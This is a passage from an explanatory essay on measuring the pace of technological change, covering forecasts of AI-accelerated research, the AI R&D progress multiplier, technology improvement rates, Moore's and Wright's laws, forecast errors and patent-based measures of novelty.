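An article on the economics site Econlib (2005) tried to make the claim testable. It argued that if innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should too, from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the next and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. Growth came nowhere near 7 or 14 percent. But Econlib took the claim to mean that the percentage itself doubles, which is superexponential, while CITP took it to mean that the yearly gain doubles in absolute units, which is steady growth of 7 percent a year. The 20,000-year calculation needs only CITP's reading, so slow productivity growth is less direct evidence against it than Econlib's test implies.

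With steady 7 percent growth, the forecast also depends on the choice of scale. If the rate of progress has always doubled every decade, the accumulated total doubles every decade too. If progress is counted in doublings, as engineers often do with chips, the 20th and 21st centuries each contain ten, so the 21st century brings exactly 100 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil called the expectation of 100 years the "intuitive linear" view and treated it as a mistake about history, but on a logarithmic scale it correctly describes the growth he predicted.

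### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, use a longer reference period. Their unit is a century of progress at roughly the average rate of the last hundred years. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce that much progress in under ten years.

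"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of progress in a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, someone flies the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy wrote after the real crisis that if he and the president's other advisers had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

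This version speeds up diplomacy along with physics, so it shows how much happened rather than what faster technology would do. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if every process sped up equally, history would follow the same path. Their second version keeps the full century of technological change but has everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, which leaves people a tenth of the usual waking time to understand each invention and agree on what to do about it.

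Their conclusions about institutions follow from this second version. Legislatures and courts keep to fixed schedules, and societies often learn by trial and error over a human lifetime, which would be far too slow. AI advisers might help, but some decisions would come before trustworthy advisers existed, and some agreements, such as one to share power, are possible only while nobody knows who will hold it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore propose that governments act beforehand by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, removing rules that stop officials from using advanced AI, and starting work on the legal status of digital minds.

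Kurzweil's rule also predicts a century of progress in the same decade, but without any such event. If the pace doubles every ten years, each decade brings as much progress as all earlier history, so 2025 to 2035 would match 1925 to 2025. The two forecasts differ on the current pace. Under Kurzweil's rule, the pace in 2025 was already nearly six times that of 2000, and one more doubling is enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from something like the historical average, so their forecast requires a roughly tenfold jump.

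They expect it to come from the supply of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the AI "population" could grow 25-fold a year. They describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, which compares 2,400 percent annual growth with 4 percent. Measured in doublings, the ratio is about 80, since AI effort would double every eleven weeks and human effort every 18 years. The argument works with either ratio. Its weaker step is from more effort to more technology, because research needs other things besides thought.

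Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar forecast in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, mainly for biology and medicine. Amodei expected powerful AI to bring in 5 to 10 years the progress that human scientists would have made in 50 to 100, and called the result the "compressed 21st century". The multiple is about ten rather than a thousand because cells, animals and patients respond at their own speed. Amodei used the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones, quantifies those returns in a model and ties them to bottlenecks in particular fields.

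### The AI R&D progress multiplier

For research on AI itself, forecasters use a version of the unit whose reference rate is the pace of progress without AI help. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, defines the AI R&D progress multiplier as the number of weeks a leading AI company would need, without AI newer than 2024, to make the algorithmic progress it now makes in one week. With a multiplier of 5, each month brings five months of progress at the reference rate. The definition holds computing power roughly fixed, so it covers only improvements in software.

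They estimated the multiplier by reasoning about the research process and by surveying AI researchers. They forecast a multiplier of 5 for an AI better than the best human coders, 25 for one better than the best AI researchers, 250 for one far better than those researchers, and 2,000 for one far better than humans at everything. They thought humans alone would need about 95 years for the last step, which would take under five months at a multiplier of 250 and 17 days at 2,000. But their 80 percent interval for the 95 years ran from 2.4 years to a million years, so the resulting dates are little more than guesses. They replaced the model in December 2025.

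Even the first figure, 5, depends on more than faster coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that such a coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest is unchanged, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. To reach 5, researchers would have to reorganise their work around faster coding, for instance by changing which experiments they run.

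Nobody can observe the company without AI, so all estimates of the present multiplier are indirect. A faster trend in AI abilities would not be enough to determine the multiplier, because it could have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four metrics but attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of product. In late 2024, four researchers at leading companies estimated the multiplier at about 1.15, compared with having no AI newer than 2022.

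A randomised trial would be the best way to measure the speedup from AI, and METR ran one in early 2025. Open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The follow-up failed because many developers refused to take part, as they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their absence probably biased the measured speedup downwards. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task took.

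Surveys are easier to run, but their results depend on the question. METR (2026) asked 349 people how much AI had raised the *value* of their work, and their answers came to between 1.6 and 2.1 times. METR prefers to measure value rather than speed because people use AI for extra tasks that were never worth doing by hand, which inflate any measure of speed. Anthropic's own staff reported larger gains. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026 the median researcher claimed to be twice as productive with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average claim for its successor, Mythos, was fourfold. Todd doubts the size of these numbers, given the METR trial. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates the true gain at about 1.6 times.

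Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then under a standard Cobb-Douglas production function, research output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times its old level.

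The result hardly depends on whether code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks, so to produce 8 times the code in the hours that remain they must be coding about 23 times faster. Their research output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, need to code only 4.8 times faster, and their research output rises 2.91-fold. The two gains are close partly by luck, because the effect of substitution cancels to a first approximation when code output rises by a factor of *e*², or 7.4, which is near the 8-fold increase here.

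The bigger doubt is whether a line of code is still worth as much as it was. In METR's early trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for that and allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the model.

These figures describe the output of researchers. They are not progress multipliers, because AI progress also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt has suggested that the overall speedup is roughly the labour gain raised to the power 0.55. The last column below applies that rule to each estimate.

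| Source of estimate | Method | Gain in labour | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Judgement | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| METR | Survey of value, 349 people | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Kwa, central estimate | Code output and an economic model | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Kwa, simplest model | Code output and an economic model | 2.83 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic staff | Self-reports on Mythos | 4 | 2.1 |

In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. That fits the upper rows but contradicts the last one, so either the staff overrated themselves or the exponent is too high. A multiplier between 1.3 and 1.8 seems most reasonable for mid-2026. At that rate, a year of work on AI software brought 16 to 22 months of progress at the old pace.

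### Adding up progress

The size of a "month of progress" depends on what is being added up, which a multiplier alone doesn't specify. For AI, one candidate is effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gap between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to reach the newer model's performance with the older algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and halves the amount needed for a given result, effective compute rises fourfold. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and a "year of progress" becomes a fixed multiple of effective compute.

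This gives a surprising result when applied to MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figures. They estimate that effective training compute is growing over 10-fold a year and think it could grow another ten-million-fold over the next decade before hitting limits on power and chips. At 10-fold a year, a ten-million-fold increase is seven years of progress. They therefore expect a decade to contain a century of technological progress in general but at most seven years of progress in training AI. These figures are consistent because the first counts inventions and the second counts orders of magnitude of an input, but "years of progress" means little unless the reader knows which is being counted.

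### What does not speed up

The unit also reduces many different speeds to one number. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg observes that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. People notice time only by comparing events, so "speeding up" means that one kind of event happens more often relative to another, or that an event now comes before one it used to follow. Sandberg calls the shortening of computing tasks "time compression" and asks what fails to keep up with it.

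Computation could still become much faster, because processors switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly than the limit for ordinary matter. Signals, by contrast, already travel at or near the speed of light. Sensors are also limited, because a faster sensor collects less light in each sample and eventually records mostly noise. Motors and valves are slower still. If a robot arm takes half a second to move, a 3-gigahertz processor waits 1.5 billion cycles for it, and a processor ten times faster would wait 15 billion.

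Some computing tasks are also hard to speed up. A thousand processors can add up a long list of numbers far faster than one because they can add pairs at the same time. They can't divide up the work of calculating the paths of three bodies pulling on one another in this way, because each step depends on the result of the last. Research includes both kinds of work. A million copies of an AI researcher could try a million ideas at once, but a ten-year study of a drug's side effects would still take ten years.

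Kurzweil's more extreme claims don't account for this. The 2001 essay imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent and think a million times faster, and concludes that they would make a century of progress in an hour. A century has about 877,000 hours, so the estimate uses only their speed of thought and assumes that everything else in science speeds up equally. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test on patients. Designing it a million times faster cuts the total from ten years to about seven, a multiplier of 1.4.

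Human oversight also lags. Sandberg distinguishes a "cybernetic gap", where a process runs too fast for anyone to steer, from an "ethical gap", where machines act faster than people can decide what they want from them. Both gaps can widen while the average pace of technology barely changes, because they depend on the difference between two speeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of an hour and 40 minutes of waking life describes such a difference, so it is more informative about the risk than the figure of a century in a decade.

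The benefits of faster computing also tend to come in jumps, as Sandberg illustrates with examples from cars. People take minutes to plan a trip, so once navigation systems in the 1990s could find a route in under a minute, more speed added only convenience. An airbag controller must decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, which dedicated electronics could do by the early 1970s. Driving requires decisions within seconds, and cars began to drive themselves over natural terrain when computers became fast enough for this in the mid-2000s. A tenfold gain in computing speed counts as the same amount of progress in all three cases, but it helped self-driving cars far more than route planners.

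## Improvement rates of individual technologies

Chips, motors and drug trials advance at such different speeds that a single figure for all of them hides most of the differences between them, so engineers and economists have measured technologies one at a time. Their usual unit is the improvement rate, *k*, the yearly percentage by which a technology's performance rises. One advantage over fatal shocks and years of progress is that researchers have used rates of this kind to make thousands of forecasts from old data and checked them against what happened next.

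### Functional performance metrics

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, began calculating improvement rates in 2003. According to MIT News, Magee wanted to know how other technologies compared with Moore's law, and found that many improved more slowly. Koh and Magee then set out a method in two papers titled *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, on information technology in 2006 and on energy in 2008.

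Some researchers classify technologies by function rather than by device. The functions are storing, moving and transforming information or energy. Each function has a functional performance metric, which is output divided by something people want to economise on, such as money, volume or weight. Information storage can be measured in megabits per dollar or per cubic centimetre, and an engine in watts per dollar or per kilogram.

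Because the metric measures what a device does, the series can continue when a different device replaces it. Magnetic tape and optical discs both store data that can be measured in megabits, so they can share a curve. Dividing by cost or size also prevents a machine from scoring higher just because it is bigger. An engine with twice as many cylinders may deliver twice the power, but if it costs twice as much, its watts per dollar stay the same.

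### Fitting k

The improvement rate *k* comes from a model in which performance, P, grows exponentially: P(t) = P(t₀)e^(k(t − t₀)). Researchers plot the natural logarithm of performance against the year and fit a line, whose slope is *k*.

*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) uses 22 measurements of watts per dollar for piston engines between 1896 and 1971. The slope of the logarithmic fit is 0.0712, or about 7.1 percent a year, so watts per dollar doubled every 9.7 years (0.693/0.0712). At that rate, a dollar bought roughly 210 times as much power at the end of the 75 years as at the start.

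A quantity that doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, has a *k* of 0.693/2, or about 35 percent a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 190 billion in 75 years. Because *k* is a continuous rate, 35 percent corresponds to a rise of 41 percent from one year to the next, and writers quote both figures for Moore's law. For piston engines, the two figures are close, at 7.1 and 7.4 percent.

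The engine data come from a much larger collection. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 technological domains, and the version they published in 2016 has 71 metrics. A domain is a set of devices that serve one function using one body of knowledge. In all 28, the logarithm of performance fitted a straight line against time well. Woo and Magee used 11 of the domains:

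| Domain | Metric | Period | *k* (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor engines | Horsepower-hours per gallon | 1920–1964 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 2.9 | 24 |
| Piston engines | Watts per dollar | 1896–1971 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| Camera sensors | Sensitivity per area | 1987–2008 | 15.6 | 4.5 |
| Magnetic tape | Megabits per dollar | 1952–2004 | 24.6 | 2.8 |
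| Wireless links | Kilobits per second | 1946–2009 | 26.0 | 2.7 |
| Optical discs | Megabits per cubic centimetre | 1981–2004 | 27.2 | 2.6 |
| Internet backbone | Kilobits per second | 1965–2004 | 35.9 | 1.9 |
| Microprocessors | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3 | 1.9 |
| CT scanners | Resolution and speed | 1971–2006 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| MRI scanners | Resolution and speed per dollar | 1980–2006 | 47.5 | 1.5 |

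Information technologies mostly improve at rates of 25 to 36 percent, while the rates for engines and motors are below 10 percent. Judging the pace of technology as a whole by computers would therefore overstate it.

The choice of metric can affect a measured improvement rate as much as the choice of technology. Tractor engines are piston engines, but their improvement rate in horsepower-hours per gallon is less than half the rate for piston engines in watts per dollar. The rate is lower because horsepower-hours per gallon measures fuel efficiency. Thermodynamics caps the work an engine can get out of a gallon of fuel, so this metric can't grow exponentially for long, whereas watts per dollar has no such obvious limit.

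The rate also depends on the dates chosen, because a single *k* summarizes a whole period and some technologies slow down considerably within it. Up to 1925, piston engines improved by 12.7 percent a year, which would double performance every five and a half years. The average over the full period was 7.1 percent, so the later rate must have been around 4 percent. CT scanners improved by 181 percent a year in their first five years, but by 37 percent a year over 35 years.

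Even so, *k* seems to capture something buyers care about. Woo and Magee compared 18 products, from washing machines to tablets, and found that those based on faster-improving technologies spread faster at first. A *k* ten points higher was associated with a 24 percent faster climb to the first tenth of the market, after allowing for price and type of buyer. The link weakened as products approached saturation. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and five of the products share the same series for electric motors.

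### Estimating k from patents

Measuring *k* directly takes decades of performance data, which most technologies lack. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) looked for a substitute in the network of citations between patents. The best predictor of *k* they found was centrality. Roughly, a patent is central if many chains of citations run through it, linking older inventions to newer ones. A domain whose patents build on central inventions tends to improve quickly.

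They tested this on 30 technologies with a known *k*, using cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a formula to some of the technologies and uses it to predict the others. Centrality explained 64 percent of the variation in improvement rates, a correlation of 0.8. An earlier patent measure, in *Quantitative Determination Of Technological Improvement* (2014), had reached 0.76.

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee then extended the method to 1,757 domains covering 97.2 percent of US patents, compared with less than 15 percent for the 30 measured technologies. They defined each domain as the patents in both a particular class of the US patent classification system and a particular class of the international one. A class in one system may group patents by device and a class in the other by use, so the overlap identifies a technology more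 precisely than either class alone.

The average estimated improvement rate was 19.2 percent a year, and 82.7 percent of domains had rates below 25 percent. About one in nine domains (201) had rates above 36.5 percent, the rate for integrated chips. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the slowest domain in the published version is hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 2 percent, and the fastest is "dynamic information exchange and support systems", at 216 percent. The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor of its rate, as Benson had found in *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*.

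The estimates for the slow majority of domains are more believable than those for the fastest. The fastest domains are mostly software, and Singh told MIT News that people have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software or clinical medicine, so the highest estimates are hard to check. The 216 percent rate for information exchange systems means a doubling every four months and a gain of more than two billion-fold in ten years. It is hard to think of anything about these systems that improved that much in a decade. The researchers also have a stake in the method, since they founded a company to sell its predictions.

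Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) applied the same idea to branches of AI in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*. They judged rule-based machine learning and knowledge representation, among other branches, to be important for future progress. But the large language models behind most recent advances came mainly from training bigger neural networks on more text. Patents may be a poor guide to a field whose leading researchers publish papers or keep their methods secret.

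### Time or production?

A fitted *k* describes how fast a technology improved without explaining why. Researchers have two main candidates for the cause. In its general form, Moore's law makes cost depend on time:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p is the cost of one unit and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Wright's law makes cost depend on experience:

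p = aX^b

Here X is the number of units ever made, *a* is the cost of the first one, and *b* is negative. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed the formula in 1936, after noticing that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. That fraction is the learning rate, 1 − 2^b. If *b* is −0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. If the first unit costs $100, the second then costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11.

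*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers an explanation for the shape of Wright's curve. A learner who keeps meeting the same kinds of situation improves exponentially. If many situations are rare, improvement follows a power law like Wright's. A factory that has built a thousand aircraft has already solved the common problems, and new ones appear less and less often. The survey adds that engineers planning the training of a large language model use Wright's curve with tokens, or fragments of text, in place of aircraft.

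The choice between the two laws matters for policy. Under Wright's law, a government that subsidises solar panels makes later panels cheaper, because manufacturers gain experience from the extra production. If Moore's law were literally true, the price would fall at the same rate without the subsidy, so a government could get cheap panels by waiting.

The difficulty is that both laws usually fit the same data. Devendra Sahal showed why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that X = X₀e^(gt). Then t = ln(X/X₀)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

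p = p₀(X/X₀)^(μ/g)

This is Wright's law with b = μ/g. Solar modules, for example, got about 10 percent cheaper each year while production doubled roughly every three years. That makes *g* about 0.23 and *b* about −0.43, or a learning rate of 26 percent. A price decline of 10 percent a year and one of 26 percent per doubling describe the same history, and data from that history can't show whether time or production caused the decline.

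The two laws' predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 15 percent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10 percent. If production instead stayed level for ten years, costs would fall by about 63 percent under Moore's law but only about 40 percent under Wright's, because cumulative production would take longer and longer to double.

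In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made the first rigorous comparison of the laws. They collected annual cost and production figures for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each, and tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data before some past date and using it to forecast the years after. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula based on economies of scale in annual production, and two hybrids.

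Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A hybrid of the two, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well but predicted badly, a typical sign of overfitting, and was dropped. For most of the formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 with each year of the forecast. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas, so the accuracy of a forecast depends more on the technology than on the formula.

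Production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case, so Sahal's relationship held and the comparison could hardly have clearly favored either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount. Wright's law again did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

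Other evidence favours time. Magee and colleagues used patents as a measure of effort and found that performance grew exponentially even in some domains where the number of patents did not. They suggest that Moore's law suits a long series of different designs, while Wright's law suits a single design made in a single factory. Woo and Magee cite earlier work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved rapidly before anyone produced them commercially, which learning from production cannot explain. In their own test, Woo and Magee found no sign that improvement slows once a product has spread widely, but this evidence is weaker because they compared periods that start in the same year and overlap heavily, which would hide a slowdown.

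The best causal evidence that production experience lowers costs comes from the Second World War. In peacetime, low prices also increase production, so a correlation between the two does not show that experience lowers costs. During the war, governments ordered tanks and aircraft to meet military needs, so production rose and fell with the fighting. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used this as a natural experiment in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time. Wartime military production may be a special case, but the result suggests that subsidies can speed up progress, though by less than Wright's law alone implies.

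More tests of the two laws should become possible as today's fast-growing industries mature. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their use grew along S-curves of remarkably similar shape. Production therefore stops growing exponentially at some point, and the two laws then give different predictions. Solar power could take a long time to reach that point. Their median forecast is that it will supply 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, about as much useful energy as the world consumes today, though the 90 percent range runs from 18 to 290.

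Applying Wright's law to a technology with little or no production history is harder. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) builds learning rates into cost estimates for fusion magnets and lasers, and treats learning as a source of uncertainty in the estimates. This is sensible because, after 100 units, a 10 percent learning rate cuts the cost by half and a 20 percent rate cuts it by more than three-quarters. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which covers the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, models learning separately for each component and distinguishes local from global learning. A single curve for the whole plant will be misleading if factory-made parts get cheaper everywhere but installation gets cheaper only with experience at each site. The 2022 tournament showed that forecasts of cheap green hydrogen have already failed once.

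### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

If the past rate is a good guide, one would like to know how good. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered this by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of cost moves by a constant trend plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In an ordinary fitted line, the cost returns to the trend after a bad year. In a random walk, shocks permanently change the cost, and the next forecast starts from the latest value. Forecast errors therefore tend to be larger for years further ahead, even if the forecaster knows the true trend.

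Suppose the forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the technology's own yearly noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error is 1.5 times the yearly noise after one year and 7.7 times after ten. With sixteen changes, the ten-year figure falls to 4.3.

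Because the formula is the same for every technology, Farmer and Lafond could pool data from 53 technologies, making 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, because years of unusually fast improvement tend to follow each other. Adding this correlation to the model corrected the predicted size of the errors. However, they chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors, and estimates from the individual series were much lower, so the good fit is partly by construction.

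Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The price of milk fell by 2 percent a year, with yearly noise of about 2 percent, while the price of DNA sequencing fell by 84 percent a year (continuously compounded), with noise of 83 percent. The researchers knew of no reason to expect this pattern. It means that forecasts have the widest error bars for fast-improving technologies, which are the ones people most want to forecast.

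Solar modules illustrate the method. Their price was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by 10 percent a year, with noise of 15 percent. The model's median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with a 95 percent range from 2 cents to about $1.20. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The range is wide because the uncertainty is large, and expert forecasts have often been worse. For several decades, for example, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

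The remaining bias seems to vary by field. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress over horizons longer than 11 years was slightly slower than the trend implied. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test on six energy technologies in which forecasts from experts and from both laws tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

### From many rates to one pace

One obstacle to using the average of these rates as a measure of the pace of technological change is selection. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power, whose cost was rising. This was reasonable for their purpose of forecasting technologies that improve, but it raised the average improvement rate from about 9 percent a year for all 66 to about 11 percent for the remaining 53. Even the full set leaves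 out inventions that failed so early that nobody kept a price series.

The product counted as one unit also changes over time. A transistor on a modern chip is a different product from the separate component of the 1960s, and a television set today has a far better picture than one from 1950. If the price per set stays the same while the picture improves, the data show no progress. Improvements in safety and cleanliness can even appear as decline. Part of the rise in the cost of nuclear and coal power paid for safer and cleaner plants, but it counts as decline when the measure is cost per kilowatt-hour. Farmer and Lafond would have liked to correct for such changes, but dropping every doubtful series would have left them with little data.

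An average rate of improvement also depends on which technologies are included and how they are weighted. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, largely because a consulting firm published their prices in a 1972 book. The mean rate is 11 percent but the median is 7 percent, because DNA sequencing and four kinds of computer hardware and electronics account for nearly half of the sum of the rates. Singh, Triulzi and Magee's mean of 19.2 percent gives hair removal the same weight as integrated chips. Weighting by spending, hours of use or lives saved would give different averages, and researchers have not agreed on which to use.

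An index that averages the levels of several technologies can accelerate even when each technology improves at a constant rate. If two technologies both start at a level of 1, and one improves by 3 percent a year and the other by 36 percent, the index grows by 19.5 percent a year at first. After ten years, the faster technology makes up almost all of the index, which then grows by 35 percent a year. Averaging the logarithms of the levels instead gives steady growth of 19.5 percent a year. An accelerating index is therefore good evidence that technology as a whole is accelerating only if this effect has been ruled out.

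## Patents and papers as records of novelty

Patent offices and journals have kept dated records of new ideas in almost every field for well over a century. Researchers use these records to estimate improvement rates, and also to study how many new ideas appear each year and how much they differ from older ones.

### Why raw counts fail

The economist Zvi Griliches, in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), called patent figures a "mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity" in a desert of data. One reason is that the number of patents granted depends on the patent office as well as on inventors. US examiners granted 58 percent of domestic applications in 1965 and 72 percent in 1967. With the same number of applications in both years, the count would have risen by 24 percent with no change in invention. Griliches traced the fall in US grants in the 1970s to tight budgets at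 the Patent Office, not to a slump in inventiveness.

Counts by industry also depend on how officials sort the patents. An early official series showed Japan, which had hardly any aircraft industry, patenting heavily in aircraft. The Patent Office had counted engine patents under both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese engines were for cars.

Changes in the law affect what inventors choose to patent. Since 2000 the US Patent Office has published most applications 18 months after filing, so applicants can no longer count on keeping their inventions secret until a patent is granted. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, reports Boot and Vladimirov's finding that the share of patents that break little new ground rose substantially after this change. Perhaps firms began to keep more of their best ideas secret.

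Many inventions are never patented. *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes studies that looked for patents on inventions entered in prize competitions. The studies generally found patents for only 10 to 30 percent of the inventions, although a Japanese study found them for nearly all prize winners. The matching misses some patents, but Clancy is fairly sure that inventors patent less than half of what they invent, and the share varies widely between industries. Patent counts can still track the pace of invention fairly well if this share stays constant, but they become misleading if it changes. Hall and Jaffe's *Measuring Science, Technology, and Innovation* (2018) makes the same point about research spending.

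Raw patent counts give every patent equal weight, although a few are extremely valuable, and Griliches notes that economists rarely know which ones. He thought the standard of novelty for a patent was low and probably similar to that for a journal article, so counts of papers have the same weakness.

Weighting each patent by the citations it receives is of limited help. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* that Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had 10 citations by 2018, the first of them from 1956. A patent that a five-year-old obtained in 2002 for a method of swinging on a swing had 11, several of them from patents on DNA-binding proteins.

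### Technology cycle time

Technology cycle time is the median age of the earlier patents that a patent cites. If those patents are 2, 3, 4, 9 and 30 years old, the cycle time is 4 years. The reasoning is that technology advances as each generation of inventions replaces the last. Inventors in a fast-moving field improve on recent work, so they cite recent patents.

In *Measuring the Pace of Technological Progress*, Kayal (1999) tested cycle time as a measure of progress on US patents for superconductors and semiconductors. In 1986 physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, and experts agreed that progress then sped up. As expected, the cycle time of superconductor patents fell, dropping below that of semiconductor patents around 1993.

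The details are less convincing. For patents on the new high-temperature materials, the cycle time was 1.8 years in 1988, 10.2 in 1989 and 3.9 in 1994. It probably rose more than fivefold in 1989 because the field was new and its few patents had to cite older work from neighbouring fields, not because progress suddenly slowed.

Patent cycle time measures how soon inventors replace one generation of technology with the next, but not how much better the next one is. The cycle time of American semiconductor patents lengthened from 4.8 years in 1979 to 6.4 in 1984, which should indicate a marked slowdown, yet the number of transistors on a chip was still doubling about every two years.

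Cycle time, the median age of cited patents, also depends on how fast patenting grows. Suppose inventors picked their citations at random from all earlier patents. If the number of new patents had always grown at 7 percent a year, the median cited patent would be about 10 years old (ln 2 divided by 0.07). At 3.5 percent, it would be about 20 years old, even though inventors chose their citations in the same way.

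### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Citations are sparse in US patents before 1947, so Kelly and colleagues compared the patents' text instead. They searched the full text of over nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 for those that differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones.

1. Give each term in a patent a weight, which is higher if the patent uses the term often and few earlier patents used it.
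2. Score the similarity of each pair of patents from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions), using the rarity of each term at the date of the older patent.
3. Add up a patent's similarity to those from the five years before it, and separately to those from the years after it.
4. Divide the later total by the earlier one. The tenth of patents with the highest ratios are the breakthroughs.

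Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor shows why the weight given to a phrase should depend on the patent's date. Tens of thousands of later patents contain "alternating current", so a weighting based on all patents would treat the phrase as common, even though it was nearly new in 1888. If a patent like Tesla's has a total similarity of 2 to earlier patents and 6 to later ones, its ratio of later to earlier similarity is 3. A routine patent in a busy field might have totals of 6 and 6, and a ratio of 1.

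Kelly and colleagues checked the measure against about 250 historically important patents. On average, these patents ranked at the 74th percentile, where a random selection would average the 50th, but the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth.

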